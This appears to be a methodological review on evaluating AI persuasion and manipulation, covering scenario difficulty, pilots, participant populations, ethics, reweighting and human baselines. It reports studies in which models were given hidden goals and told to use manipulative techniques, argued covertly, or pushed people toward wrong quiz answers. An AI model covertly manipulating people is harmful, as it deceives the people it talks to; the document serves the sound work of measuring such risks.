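Shanghai AI Lab recruited 8,913 people, each of whom discussed three topics drawn at random from a list of nine. The topics included self-driving cars, nuclear energy, the genetic engineering of unborn babies and the use of AI in criminal sentencing. Averaged over all nine topics, the models' success rates ranged from 41.1% to 63.1%. (The report mentions ten models but gives results for nine.) The data could support a breakdown by topic, because three conversations per person make about 26,700 in total, or nearly 3,000 per topic, enough to estimate each topic's success rate to within about 2 percentage points.

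The lab's other measure, the average shift in opinion, should be interpreted carefully. For the model Qwen 2.5 72B, the report gives a mean shift of 1.83 points, a standard deviation of 1.42 and a success rate of 41.1%. These figures can't all describe the same conversations, because if 58.9% of people moved by zero or less, a mean of 1.83 would require a standard deviation of at least 2.2. The mean probably leaves out the failures or ignores the direction of the change, and either would make the average effect look larger than it was.

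The other large experiment used 707 issues. For the first round of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten statements from YouGov polls, choosing ones with moderate public support to avoid floor and ceiling effects. They built the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from statements that GPT-4o wrote on 15 policy areas, removing any that were irrelevant, unclear or badly phrased. With so many issues, no single one can affect the average much. But the more than 91,000 persuasive conversations come to only about 130 per issue, spread across many models and instructions, which is too few to say much about any particular issue.

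In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues, which allows a direct comparison. On immigration, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. On the minimum wage, they argued against raising it to $15 an hour. The table gives the increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side, in percentage points over a placebo group.

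| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average | 20.3 | 13.6 |

Changing the issue made a 6.7-point difference, while the best and worst models on the same issue were only about 4 points apart. The weakest model on immigration did better than the strongest model on the minimum wage. If one laboratory had tested Grok 4 on immigration and another had tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the minimum wage, readers would have concluded that Grok was more persuasive. The models ranked in the same order on each issue, except that the bottom two changed places.

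The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the topic, because the chatbots argued for one policy and against the other. People who already held the chatbot's view couldn't be won over, so the starting share of supporters also affected the result. The side the AI argues can matter even when the topic stays the same. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversation, reports effects that depended on which stance the AI argued for. A brief should therefore specify both the topic and the side.

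Topics don't always differ this much. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used eight causes, including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare, and described most of the effects as fairly consistent across them.

Differences in measurement also complicate comparisons between broader domains. Akbulut and colleagues used the same sequence of steps to test manipulation in public policy, finance and health, but adjusted the belief questions and the behaviour measure to suit each domain. If a model does better in finance than in health, people may be easier to manipulate about money, or it may simply take less persuasion to change the finance measure.

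### What the target gives up

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, but signing a petition means giving up a little privacy, and donating costs money. In the first of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured several outcomes after the same conversations. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points and raised donations by 4.9% of participants' available bonus, or about £0.08 each. When participants could earn more for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, the AI added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. The units differ, so the numbers don't form a strict scale of difficulty, but the AI only slightly increased the outcomes that required money or effort.

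Who is hard to persuade also depends on whether the model is trying to change an opinion or prompt an action. In these experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among people who already did. Limited room on the scale did not explain the difference. An opponent therefore has a lot of headroom for a change of opinion but is hard to get a signature from. Dividing by headroom makes sense for beliefs but not for actions, where the evaluator should record prior support and fix the mix of supporters and opponents.

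Weak evidence from automated tests suggests that what the target gives up also affects which models do well. Dementaviciute and colleagues sorted eight tests by what the simulated target stood to lose: nothing, its answer to a question, a personal commitment or money. Tests in the same category ranked the models fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.13 for tests in different categories. But this was one of eighteen groupings, and after correction for that, a gap this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.23).

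### Turns, and information about the target

A conversation gives the model more chances than a single message. In the 707-issue experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by a further 2.94. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and a further 3.60. (The paper describes the gain for GPT-4o as 41%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

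This comparison can't show what each extra turn adds, because the conversations also contained more words than the message and let the models respond to objections. Until a study varies only the number of turns, it is safest to give every model the same limits and not to compare scores across tests with different ones. Published limits vary. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, MakeMePay allows up to ten, and a test on eating less meat always runs for five.

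Giving a model information about the participant made it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In later rounds they added nine facts, such as age, education and political party, and trained models to use them. On average, this personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than 1 point.

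This result should not be generalized to phishing-like tasks. A political argument works on almost anyone who cares about the issue, whereas a cover story has to fit the recipient's work, so knowing the recipient's job could matter far more in phishing. The brief should at least give every model the same facts about the target. If the models can also search for information, finding it is part of their skill, but the amount available is part of the scenario and should be the same for all of them.

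### Floor and ceiling effects

When nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails, a test can't separate good persuaders from mediocre ones. A later version of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), shows such a ceiling. Ten newer models tried to reverse a simulated voter's opinions, and seven succeeded more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 98.8%, although Gemini moved the voter further on average (5.21 points versus 4.87).

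A ceiling can also change how models rank. Qwen3-Max had the fourth-highest success rate, 95.5%, but the second-smallest average shift, 3.25 points. Seed-OSS-36B had the third-largest shift, 4.37 points, but only the seventh-highest success rate. A model could achieve a high success rate by almost always moving the voter a little, and moving the voter further did not raise that rate.

Saturation also increases the number of attempts needed to tell models apart. Suppose one model has twice the odds of success of another. If the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time in a scenario, the stronger one succeeds 67% of the time, and about 130 attempts per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the weaker model succeeds 98% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99% of the time, and the same chance of detection takes about 2,400 attempts per model. The same increase occurs when success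 rates are near zero.

### Expert ratings and pilots

An evaluator can estimate difficulty before the main test by asking experts to rate the briefs or by piloting the scenarios.

Expert rating is cheap, exposes nobody to manipulation, and works for scenarios that would be too harmful to run on people. The experts should see only the brief, since ratings of the finished messages would also reflect the models' skill. But ratings can at best rank scenarios by difficulty, not predict success rates, and the ranking may be wrong. All four of Chen and colleagues' models moved Americans more on college tuition for illegal immigrants than on the minimum wage, which was hardly obvious in advance. Opinion polls can help with part of the problem by showing roughly how much room people's opinions have to move, as they did for the ten YouGov statements.

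An evaluator can measure difficulty directly in a pilot by running one reference persuader on every scenario and using its success rate as the estimate. The reference has to stay the same, because otherwise a difference between persuaders could be mistaken for a difference in difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' human comparison, a campaign advertisement on immigration moved opinion by 13.5 percentage points, and one on the minimum wage, from an earlier study, moved it by an estimated 5.9. The chatbots also moved opinion more on immigration, but the immigration advertisement may have been better made. Using a single dated version of a language model, with fixed instructions and settings, avoids this problem.

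The main weakness of a pilot is that a scenario that is hard for the reference model may not be equally hard for other models. The test on eating less meat uses one simulated person who is easy to persuade and one who is hard to persuade. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the rankings of fifteen models differed between the two, with a correlation of −0.30. Each model had only 40 conversations with each person, and a correlation of that size across fifteen models is compatible with no relationship. Still, the result suggests that performance on easy targets is a poor guide to performance on hard ones. Using two or three dissimilar reference models would show which scenarios are hard for all of them. Dementaviciute and colleagues set their sample sizes using a pilot with three models of very different capability and two similar ones, and the same mix would suit this purpose.

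A pilot could run as follows. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Write about twice as many briefs as the final test needs, and fix every part of each one.
2. Run the reference persuader about 50 times on each scenario, with targets from the same population as the main test, since susceptibility differs between countries and other groups. Don't reuse the same people later. Ask a control group the same final question without any persuasion, because a request that most people would grant anyway will otherwise look like an easy scenario.
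3. Discard scenarios in which the reference succeeds less than about 5% or more than about 90% of the time. Before discarding one at the bottom, try the strongest model available, because the scenario may be hard but not impossible.
4. Sort the remaining scenarios into bands of difficulty and take a similar number from each. Spread every topic over several bands, so that a model that is good at one topic doesn't look as if it were good at hard scenarios.
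5. Measure the chosen scenarios again with new targets, and use the new success rates as the difficulty estimates.
6. Set aside a random part of each band, perhaps a third, and keep it unpublished.

Fifty attempts are enough for rough sorting. If the true success rate is 50%, the estimate will usually be within 14 percentage points of it. If all 50 attempts fail, the true rate is probably below 7%. The second measurement is necessary because some scenarios land in the top or bottom band by luck, and their success rates will tend to move back towards the middle when measured again.

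The discard limits favour hard scenarios because the tested models may be stronger than the reference. A model with four times the reference's odds of success would raise the success rate on a hard scenario from 5% to 17%, which is still informative, but on an easy one from 80% to 94%, which is nearly useless. When the tested models are likely to be much stronger, the evaluator should also lower the upper limit.

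Publishing scenarios lets other researchers repeat a test, which is partly why Hackenburg and colleagues released their full list of issues. But later models may have seen published scenarios in training, or their developers may have tuned them to do well on those scenarios. Keeping some scenarios unpublished helps detect this. If a new model does much better on published scenarios than on unpublished ones from the same difficulty bands, and the reference does not, the new model has probably benefited from exposure.

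The evaluator will need to add harder scenarios as models improve, and can place them on the same scale by running the original reference model on them. This works only if the reference model is still available, so a model with downloadable weights is a safer choice than one its developer can withdraw. Once many AI models have faced the same scenarios, item response models can estimate scenario difficulty and AI skill together, but a new test doesn't yet have the data for that.

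## Choosing the people a model is tested on

A pilot shows how hard a scenario is for the people who took part in it. The same scenario can be much easier or harder for other people, so a difficulty estimate is incomplete unless researchers state which population it applies to.

Groups can differ greatly in how they respond to phishing. For *Phishing in an Academic Community*, Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018) sent three simulated phishing emails to undergraduates at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Each email went to 450 students, 150 from each of three colleges. More than 90% opened it, and the table shows the share of those students who clicked.

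| Theme of the email | Arts, humanities and social sciences | Natural and mathematical sciences | Engineering and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill for an online order | 74% | 55% | 20% |
| Prize draw | 95% | 83% | 74% |
| Expiring university account | 68% | 49% | 22% |

The billing email fooled 74% of arts students, and the prize email fooled 74% of engineering students. That figure alone doesn't show whether a moderately persuasive email went to a trusting group or a very persuasive email went to a wary one.

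The gap between the colleges also depends on the email. The click rate for arts students was 54 percentage points higher than for engineering students on the billing email, but only 21 points higher on the prize email, which nearly all arts students clicked. The odds ratios are closer, at about 11 and 7, and with so few students the true ratios could be equal. An evaluator who wants to apply a group difference measured in one scenario to another should therefore use odds ratios instead of percentage points.

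A difference between groups can also be caused by something other than the trait that defines them. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, each of whom received eight simulated phishing emails. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most, and those in their fifties clicked more than those in their twenties or over 60. Staff who spent the day in one specialised program, such as shop workers at a till, clicked more than both office workers and people who hardly used a computer. Most of these specialised users were women. Once the researchers accounted for the type of computer use, gender had no detectable effect (p = 0.63). A company that recorded gender but not job type could easily have attributed the extra clicks to gender.

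Expertise can make people easier or harder to fool. A cover story that fits someone's job is more believable, an assumption built into the Phish Scale. But Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, their review of 45 phishing studies, that bank employees should also be better at spotting a fake email from a bank.

Experience with AI also affects how easily an AI can persuade someone. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training were harder for an AI to persuade afterwards. Neither self-rated AI literacy nor trust in AI explained the effect, so a questionnaire on these may not identify who is hard to persuade. Success rates may also go out of date as the public gains more experience with chatbots.

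Evaluators should measure such characteristics before the test. Diaz and colleagues surveyed students after the emails had gone out and found that 80% of those who said they understood phishing had clicked, compared with 28% of those who had never heard of it. The researchers had no convincing explanation, but students who fell for an email may then have learned what phishing was.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

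Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest comparison of populations in research on AI manipulation. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups:

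- **Explicit instructions.** The model had a hidden goal and orders to use manipulative techniques.
- **No explicit instructions.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal, but with orders not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Control.** Participants talked to no model and turned over information cards that favoured one side.

Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. They then received two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one for money.

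| Domain | Belief | Commitment in principle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
| Finance | Split between a safe and a risky fund | See a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | See a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

A belief counted as "flipped" if it started on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. It counted as "strengthened" if it started neutral or on the same side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Each participant could therefore meet only one of these definitions.

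The next table gives odds ratios compared with the cards. The first number in each cell is with explicit instructions and the second is without them. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
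| Commitment in principle | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model did best in finance and worst in health. In health, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did when it had no explicit instructions. Participants in the health experiments also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safety rules on health made it duller to talk to.

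The odds ratio of 4.76 for finance comes largely from weak cards, so it doesn't show that people are easiest to manipulate about money. The cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of eligible participants in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. With explicit instructions, the model strengthened the beliefs of 49% in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health, so finance was the lowest of the three. Flipped beliefs fit the paper's conclusion better, since the model flipped the beliefs of 65% of eligible participants in finance, 55% in health and 49% in policy.

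#### Manipulative techniques and success

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They did this only for the policy experiments and used a language model as the judge. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was given explicit instructions and in 8.8% when it was not.

More than tripling the amount of manipulation made little difference to the results. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. Across all three domains, explicit instructions gave the higher odds ratio in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, but only three of the differences were significant. Telling a model to manipulate people probably makes it slightly more effective, but counting its manipulative responses is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

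Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where the participant's beliefs did not change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were more common where they did. These are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting. The judge was also unreliable on borderline cases, with an accuracy of 95% on clear examples but 57% on a set chosen to be difficult.

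### Why the countries differed

The abstract warns that results from one region may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests. The UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. (The text says that 9 of 14 UK–US tests were not significant, but the published table has 12 tests, of which 7 were not.)

These tests can't show that the AI's effect differed between countries, because they pool the AI groups with the control group. Suppose that 20% of people in one country sign a petition after reading the cards and 30% after talking to the model, and that in another country the figures are 40% and 50%. The pooled test would find a big difference between the countries, although the model added 10 points in both. An evaluator has to measure how much the model adds over the cards in each country, then compare those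 effects. With equal numbers of people from two countries, detecting a difference between the effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

There are several possible reasons for the difference in outcomes.

In policy and health, the Indian sample made more commitments of both kinds than the other samples, but fewer of its members strengthened their beliefs. This pattern doesn't fit well with people in India being either easier or harder to persuade.

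The policies differed by country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Americans discussed public broadcasting, Medicaid and facial recognition. The Indian funds also promised higher returns, with a gain of 12% in a good year for the safe fund instead of 8%. These differences in materials can't fully explain why India's results differed, because the paper lists only one set of health supplements, and India differed from both other countries on all four health outcomes.

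The stakes differed by country. People could donate a bonus of £3 in the UK, $3 in the US or ₹180 in India. At market rates ₹180 is worth about $2, but it buys more in India than $2 does in the US. In the finance task, British participants had £1 to invest and Americans had $1. The Indian amount is given as ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in the appendix. British and American participants read that they could lose half of the money, and Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all".

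Some populations are more inclined to agree to a researcher's request or to avoid the ends of a scale. Together, these habits would produce more commitments and fewer strengthened beliefs, as happened in India. Answering style seems at least as plausible an explanation as susceptibility to persuasion, but the published comparison can't confirm it.

A better comparison would use some identical scenarios in every country and make the bonus worth the same number of minutes' pay in each. It would also include a request that nobody had argued for, such as joining an unrelated mailing list, to measure how readily people say yes. If Indian participants agreed to that more often too, a general tendency to say yes would explain at least part of the gap.

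### Online panels and employees

Most AI persuasion tests recruit from online panels, whose members are paid to take part in studies. Panels are quick and make it easy to assign thousands of people at random. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who recruited from a UK panel for their petition experiments, note that it may be difficult to get people to engage in the same way without paying them.

Panels that anyone can join are also a poor way to find out what a population believes. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares them with panels whose members the pollster selects at random. This problem matters less in a persuasion experiment. If panel members are unusually left-wing, both the AI group and the control group will be, so the difference between the groups may still be right for the population. It will be wrong if the AI is more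 effective on left-wing people. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because it covers only chance differences from random assignment, not how people came to join the panel. Langer (2026) quotes similar advice from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which calls a margin of sampling error "misleading" for opt-in samples.

*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compares 13,053 people from nine sources. It reports that samples with demographic quotas resembled the US population more closely, but the people in them answered less carefully, largely because more of them were on mobile phones. Two simple attention checks at the start improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

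Recruiting from outside the panels doesn't remove the problem of who volunteers. Kalla emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three US states, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Volunteers can also differ from other people in the behaviour the test measures. Among the students who opened Diaz and colleagues' email about an expiring account, 46% clicked, compared with 75% of those who later answered the survey.

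Employees are the natural choice for phishing tests because they get the message in their own inbox during the working day. But results from one workforce may depend on its jobs, training and software. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees whose mail program showed a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in a group of about the same size without warnings. An employer also has power over its staff, so the data should never reach anyone who assesses their performance. The company in that experiment gave the researchers only anonymised records and promised not to use them for assessment.

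### What participants know

Telling people about a test can raise or lower the success rate it measures. Zhuo and colleagues note that participants who know they are in a phishing study may be more cautious than usual, or less cautious because nothing bad can happen to them. An evaluator therefore can't correct for this effect by assuming that success rates would be higher outside the study.

Phishing researchers usually avoid the problem by not telling people that they are being studied. Lain and colleagues' participants knew that their employer sometimes sent simulated phishing emails, but they did not specifically consent to the study and were not debriefed. Diaz and colleagues debriefed everyone afterwards, as their ethics board required.

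Secret tests can also disturb people who never agreed to take part. At the company, a simulated email impersonating the chief executive caused so much confusion that the organisers cancelled it. The prize email at the University of Maryland led the student events board, the IT department and the campus police to issue warnings within hours. Such warnings also spoil the measurement, because people who see them before opening the email are harder to fool.

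In most persuasion tests, people agree to take part but don't learn the purpose until later. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health experiments that they were trying out a new AI platform, then debriefed them and required them to take a quiz on the debriefing. Kalla's participants agreed in advance that they might see persuasive information, but weren't told when or on what subject. Those whose chatbot argued covertly were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). For those whose chatbot argued openly, the difference was 1.55 standard deviations.

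General consent followed by a full debriefing seems the best default. It leaves participants somewhat suspicious, but the control group is equally suspicious if it gets the same consent form. An evaluator can also ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether the effect differs among those who guessed correctly.

### Real and token stakes

Hackenburg and colleagues counted a petition signature only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website and agreed to get updates from the organisation.

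They also varied the stakes by randomly giving participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. In the £2 and £4 groups, the AI raised donations by £0.12, roughly 4% of the average £3 bonus, compared with 4.9% across all four groups. The effect as a share of the bonus was therefore only somewhat smaller at higher stakes, but even £4 is tiny compared with what a real fraudster might ask for.

Akbulut and colleagues made the stakes feel real to participants, but the charity, the funds and the supplements were invented. This lets researchers ask about investments and health without endangering anyone. It works only as long as participants believe the story, and people who take part in many studies may have learned to doubt it.

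### Quotas on starting belief

The share of opponents in a sample affects the result, so an evaluator may want to hold it constant with a quota, for example 40% opponents, 20% neutral people and 40% supporters.

The right mix of people who agree and disagree with a position depends on the outcome being measured. A test of attitude change needs plenty of people who disagree, but a test of petition signing or donations also needs people who already agree. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a sample of only opponents would have missed most of the effect on signatures.

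Quotas cost money because the evaluator has to screen people and turn some away. Asking for an opinion beforehand may also reveal the topic or make people want to stay consistent with their first answer. Asking a few days earlier, among questions on other subjects, reduces both problems, but some participants won't come back. A quota for an uncommon view makes the people who hold it a larger share of the sample than of the population, so the evaluator has to reweight the results.

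### What ethics rules out

Evaluators can't ethically test whether a model can talk people out of their savings or their medication. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they measured small losses instead. They also prompted the model to behave more aggressively with simulated participants than they considered acceptable with real ones. Researchers have good reason to leave out people who are ill, in debt or otherwise vulnerable, though these are often the people a manipulator would look for.

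Ethical experiments can't cause severe harm, so evidence about it is always indirect. This matters for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Using results about a £3 donation to predict whether people could be manipulated into losing a pension is an extrapolation, and it could overestimate or underestimate the risk. People think harder when more is at stake, and they may ask a relative or a bank first. But a real manipulator can spend months on one person, can choose the most vulnerable people, and never has to debrief them.

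Even a trial that could measure severe harm would probably be too small to find it. If none of 1,000 participants suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants. At that rate, 3,000 out of a million users would be harmed.

Small stakes are more useful for comparing models than for predicting damage. If one model gets twice as many people as another to give up part of a bonus, it is reasonable to worry more about that model. To learn about larger losses, an evaluator can test several stakes within the ethical range and see how quickly the effect shrinks as the stake grows. An effect that disappears between £1 and £4 is less worrying than one that stays level, although neither result shows what would happen at £10,000.

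### Reweighting results to a stated population

When a sample has the wrong mix of people, an evaluator can calculate what the result would have been with the right mix:

result in the target population = sum over the groups of (group's share of the target population × result in that group)

For example, the click rates among people who opened the billing email at the University of Maryland were 74% in arts, 55% in sciences and 20% in engineering. At a university with 60% arts, 30% science and 10% engineering students, the expected rate would be 63%. At one with 15% arts, 15% science and 70% engineering students, it would be 33%. Diaz and colleagues report a rate of 49% for all openers, which applies only where the three colleges are about equally large.

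The same method works for effects. For example, in Kalla's comparison of open and covert persuasion, the chatbots argued against each person's view on universal basic income. Among participants who weren't neutral, about 65% supported the policy and 35% opposed it. The target population might instead have 40% supporters and 60% opponents. Effects are in standard deviations.

| | Share of sample | Share of target | Effect of open conversation | Effect of covert persuasion |
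|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 65% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.022 |
| Opponents | 35% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.057 |
| **Average in the sample** | | | **0.35** | **0.034** |
| **Average in the target** | | | **0.30** | **0.043** |

The open conversation becomes less effective and covert persuasion more effective, so the ratio between them falls from about 10 to 7. Open conversation is still more effective, and Kalla's main conclusion would hold. Supporters were easier to persuade openly and opponents covertly, so a correction can't treat the same group as "easy" everywhere. The covert figures are uncertain, though, and the difference between the groups in those figures may have more to do with the chatbot than with the people, since it found more chances to argue for the policy than against it.

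Averaging several groups' odds ratios generally does not give the odds ratio for the whole population. The evaluator should instead reweight the success rates of the AI group and the control group separately, then calculate the odds ratio from the two reweighted rates.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people end up counting for many. The approximate number of participants that the weighted sample is worth is:

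effective sample size = number of participants / sum over the groups of (target share² / sample share)

Of the 2,566 people who finished Kalla's experiment, 51.1% were Democrats, 16.7% Republicans and 32.2% neither. Among registered voters in the three states, the shares were 39.3%, 31.3% and 29.3%. Weighting the sample to match those voters by party would reduce its effective size modestly, to about 2,220. If the sample had been 60% Democrats, 2% Republicans and 38% neither, the same weighting would reduce it to fewer than 500.

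Reweighting also corrects only for the characteristics the evaluator chose, which may not be the ones that affect the results. In an older comparison of ten survey samples, Pew Research Center found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race and education poorly predicted how accurate its answers were. For persuasion tests, starting belief and experience with AI are probably better choices than demographics alone, if someone has also measured them in the target population.

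Weighting can't correct for leaving a group out of a study. A study that excludes people with gambling problems has no estimate of the effect on them to multiply by their share of the population, and giving the other participants more weight would assume that people with gambling problems respond the same way. The evaluator should instead define the target population more narrowly, for example as "UK adults without a gambling problem who use chatbots", and leave the excluded group out of the claim.

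## Choosing what the model is compared with

With the scenarios and the population settled, the evaluator still has to choose a baseline, and this choice can decide whether a model looks dangerous. Suppose a new model talks 28% of people into joining a mailing list. The evaluator has also randomly assigned people from the same population to six other conditions, with these invented results:

| Baseline | Success rate | New model's lead (points) | Question the evaluator can answer |
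|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | +18 | How many more people join than if nobody had contacted them? |
| Neutral text or chat | 12% | +16 | How much do the model's arguments add to the time and attention? |
| Static one-sided text | 22% | +6 | What does a conversation add to a leaflet? |
| Ordinary human | 20% | +8 | Is the model better than an untrained person? |
| Paid expert | 31% | −3 | Could the model replace a professional? |
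| Last year's model | 26% | +2 | Has the risk grown since the last release? |

The model nearly triples the sign-ups compared with no message, but does slightly worse than a paid expert. Anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the results can make the model look strong or weak, so the evaluator should name the main baseline before the test begins.

A control group that gets no message shows what would have happened anyway. But people who chat with a model also spend several minutes thinking, and some may change their minds for that reason alone. Giving the control group a neutral conversation helps account for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, the control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

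When the model is compared with a static one-sided text, such as the cards Akbulut and colleagues used, the result depends on how persuasive the text is. An evaluator could shrink the model's lead just by writing a more persuasive one. It is safer to use a text that some organisation already distributes, and to publish it with the results.

An earlier model is a convenient fixed reference because it doesn't get tired or change its approach. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues reran, a judge compares each model's text with one written by GPT-4. The resulting win rate only shows how often the judge preferred the model's text, which might not change anyone's mind even if it beats GPT-4's. When the targets are people, the evaluator should run the old model again alongside the new one, since the earlier participants may have been easier or harder to persuade.

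A neutral group is worth including in every test, whatever the main baseline is. Without one, when a model ties with a human, a reader can't tell whether both were persuasive or neither was.

### Human persuaders with a reason to try

Human persuaders are a weak baseline when they have nothing to gain from persuading anyone. Two sets of experiments paid them, and one set also recruited experts.

The larger set comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its first three studies covered ten stances on UK policy, and participants chatted without being told whether their partner was human. The leads below are in points on a 0–100 attitude scale.

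| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited from an online panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Won through a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose their issues, researched them, and practised for about 1.5 hours | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically 10,000 career conversations; got the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

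The AI's lead over professional canvassers was slightly larger than its lead over the tournament winners, so a job title is a poor guide to how strong a baseline is. The canvassers developed their skill in fundraising conversations, and some of it may not carry over to typed ones. The lead over the debaters depends on which AI conversations they are compared with. It is 4.6 points when the researchers pool the AI's results across studies, and 6.0 when they use only the study in which the debaters took part.

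*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

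Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader defended 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). That answer was assigned at random, so someone working alone would have chosen it about 50% of the time. Claude therefore added about 17.5 points and the humans about 10.

For a fair comparison, the humans and the model need the same brief, time, facts and length. Neither experiment fully achieved this.

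| | AI and elite debaters | Claude and paid participants |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Same stance; the AI also had instructions to rely on information | Same answer to defend; Claude also had instructions on style |
| Time | Debaters prepared in advance, then took 95 seconds per reply; the AI took less than one | Short chats, which favour a fast writer |
| Facts | Debaters had their own research; the AI had what it learned in training | Claude's instructions included the correct answers to the trivia questions |
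| Length | 54 words per message for debaters, 294 for the AI | 14 words per question for humans, 70 for Claude |

Telling the human persuaders to use more facts, as the AI was told to, would probably not have closed the gap, even though earlier research found that relying on information was the most effective strategy. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones. In the quiz, the comparison on trivia is fair only if the human persuaders also knew the answers. Otherwise, Claude's lead partly reflects knowledge that the evaluator gave it.

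#### Slowing the AI down

The difference in length and speed mattered most. In the second study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers slowed some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages to the same average length. The models tended to miss a word limit, so the researchers gave them a new target each day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

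If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 words over the remaining conversations would bring the model's overall average to 51, though individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

The restricted AI did no better than debaters who had extra coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at key moments. Without the restriction, the AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

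Both comparisons are useful. A campaign considering replacing its staff with AI would not slow the AI down, so the unrestricted result is the relevant one for judging that risk. The restricted result shows that the AI's lead came from how much it could write. At the same length and speed, its arguments were no more persuasive than an expert's. The unrestricted comparison may still slightly overstate the AI's advantage, because the platform stopped people from pasting, and from typing while they waited, to keep out AI-written text. This also kept them from using the prepared answers that a real campaign team would have.

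The researchers also adjusted for the number of checkable facts in each conversation. This left a gap of 0.9 points between humans and unrestricted AI, too small to distinguish from zero. The result helps explain the AI's lead, but no adjustment for what the persuader wrote can show that humans and the AI were equally persuasive.

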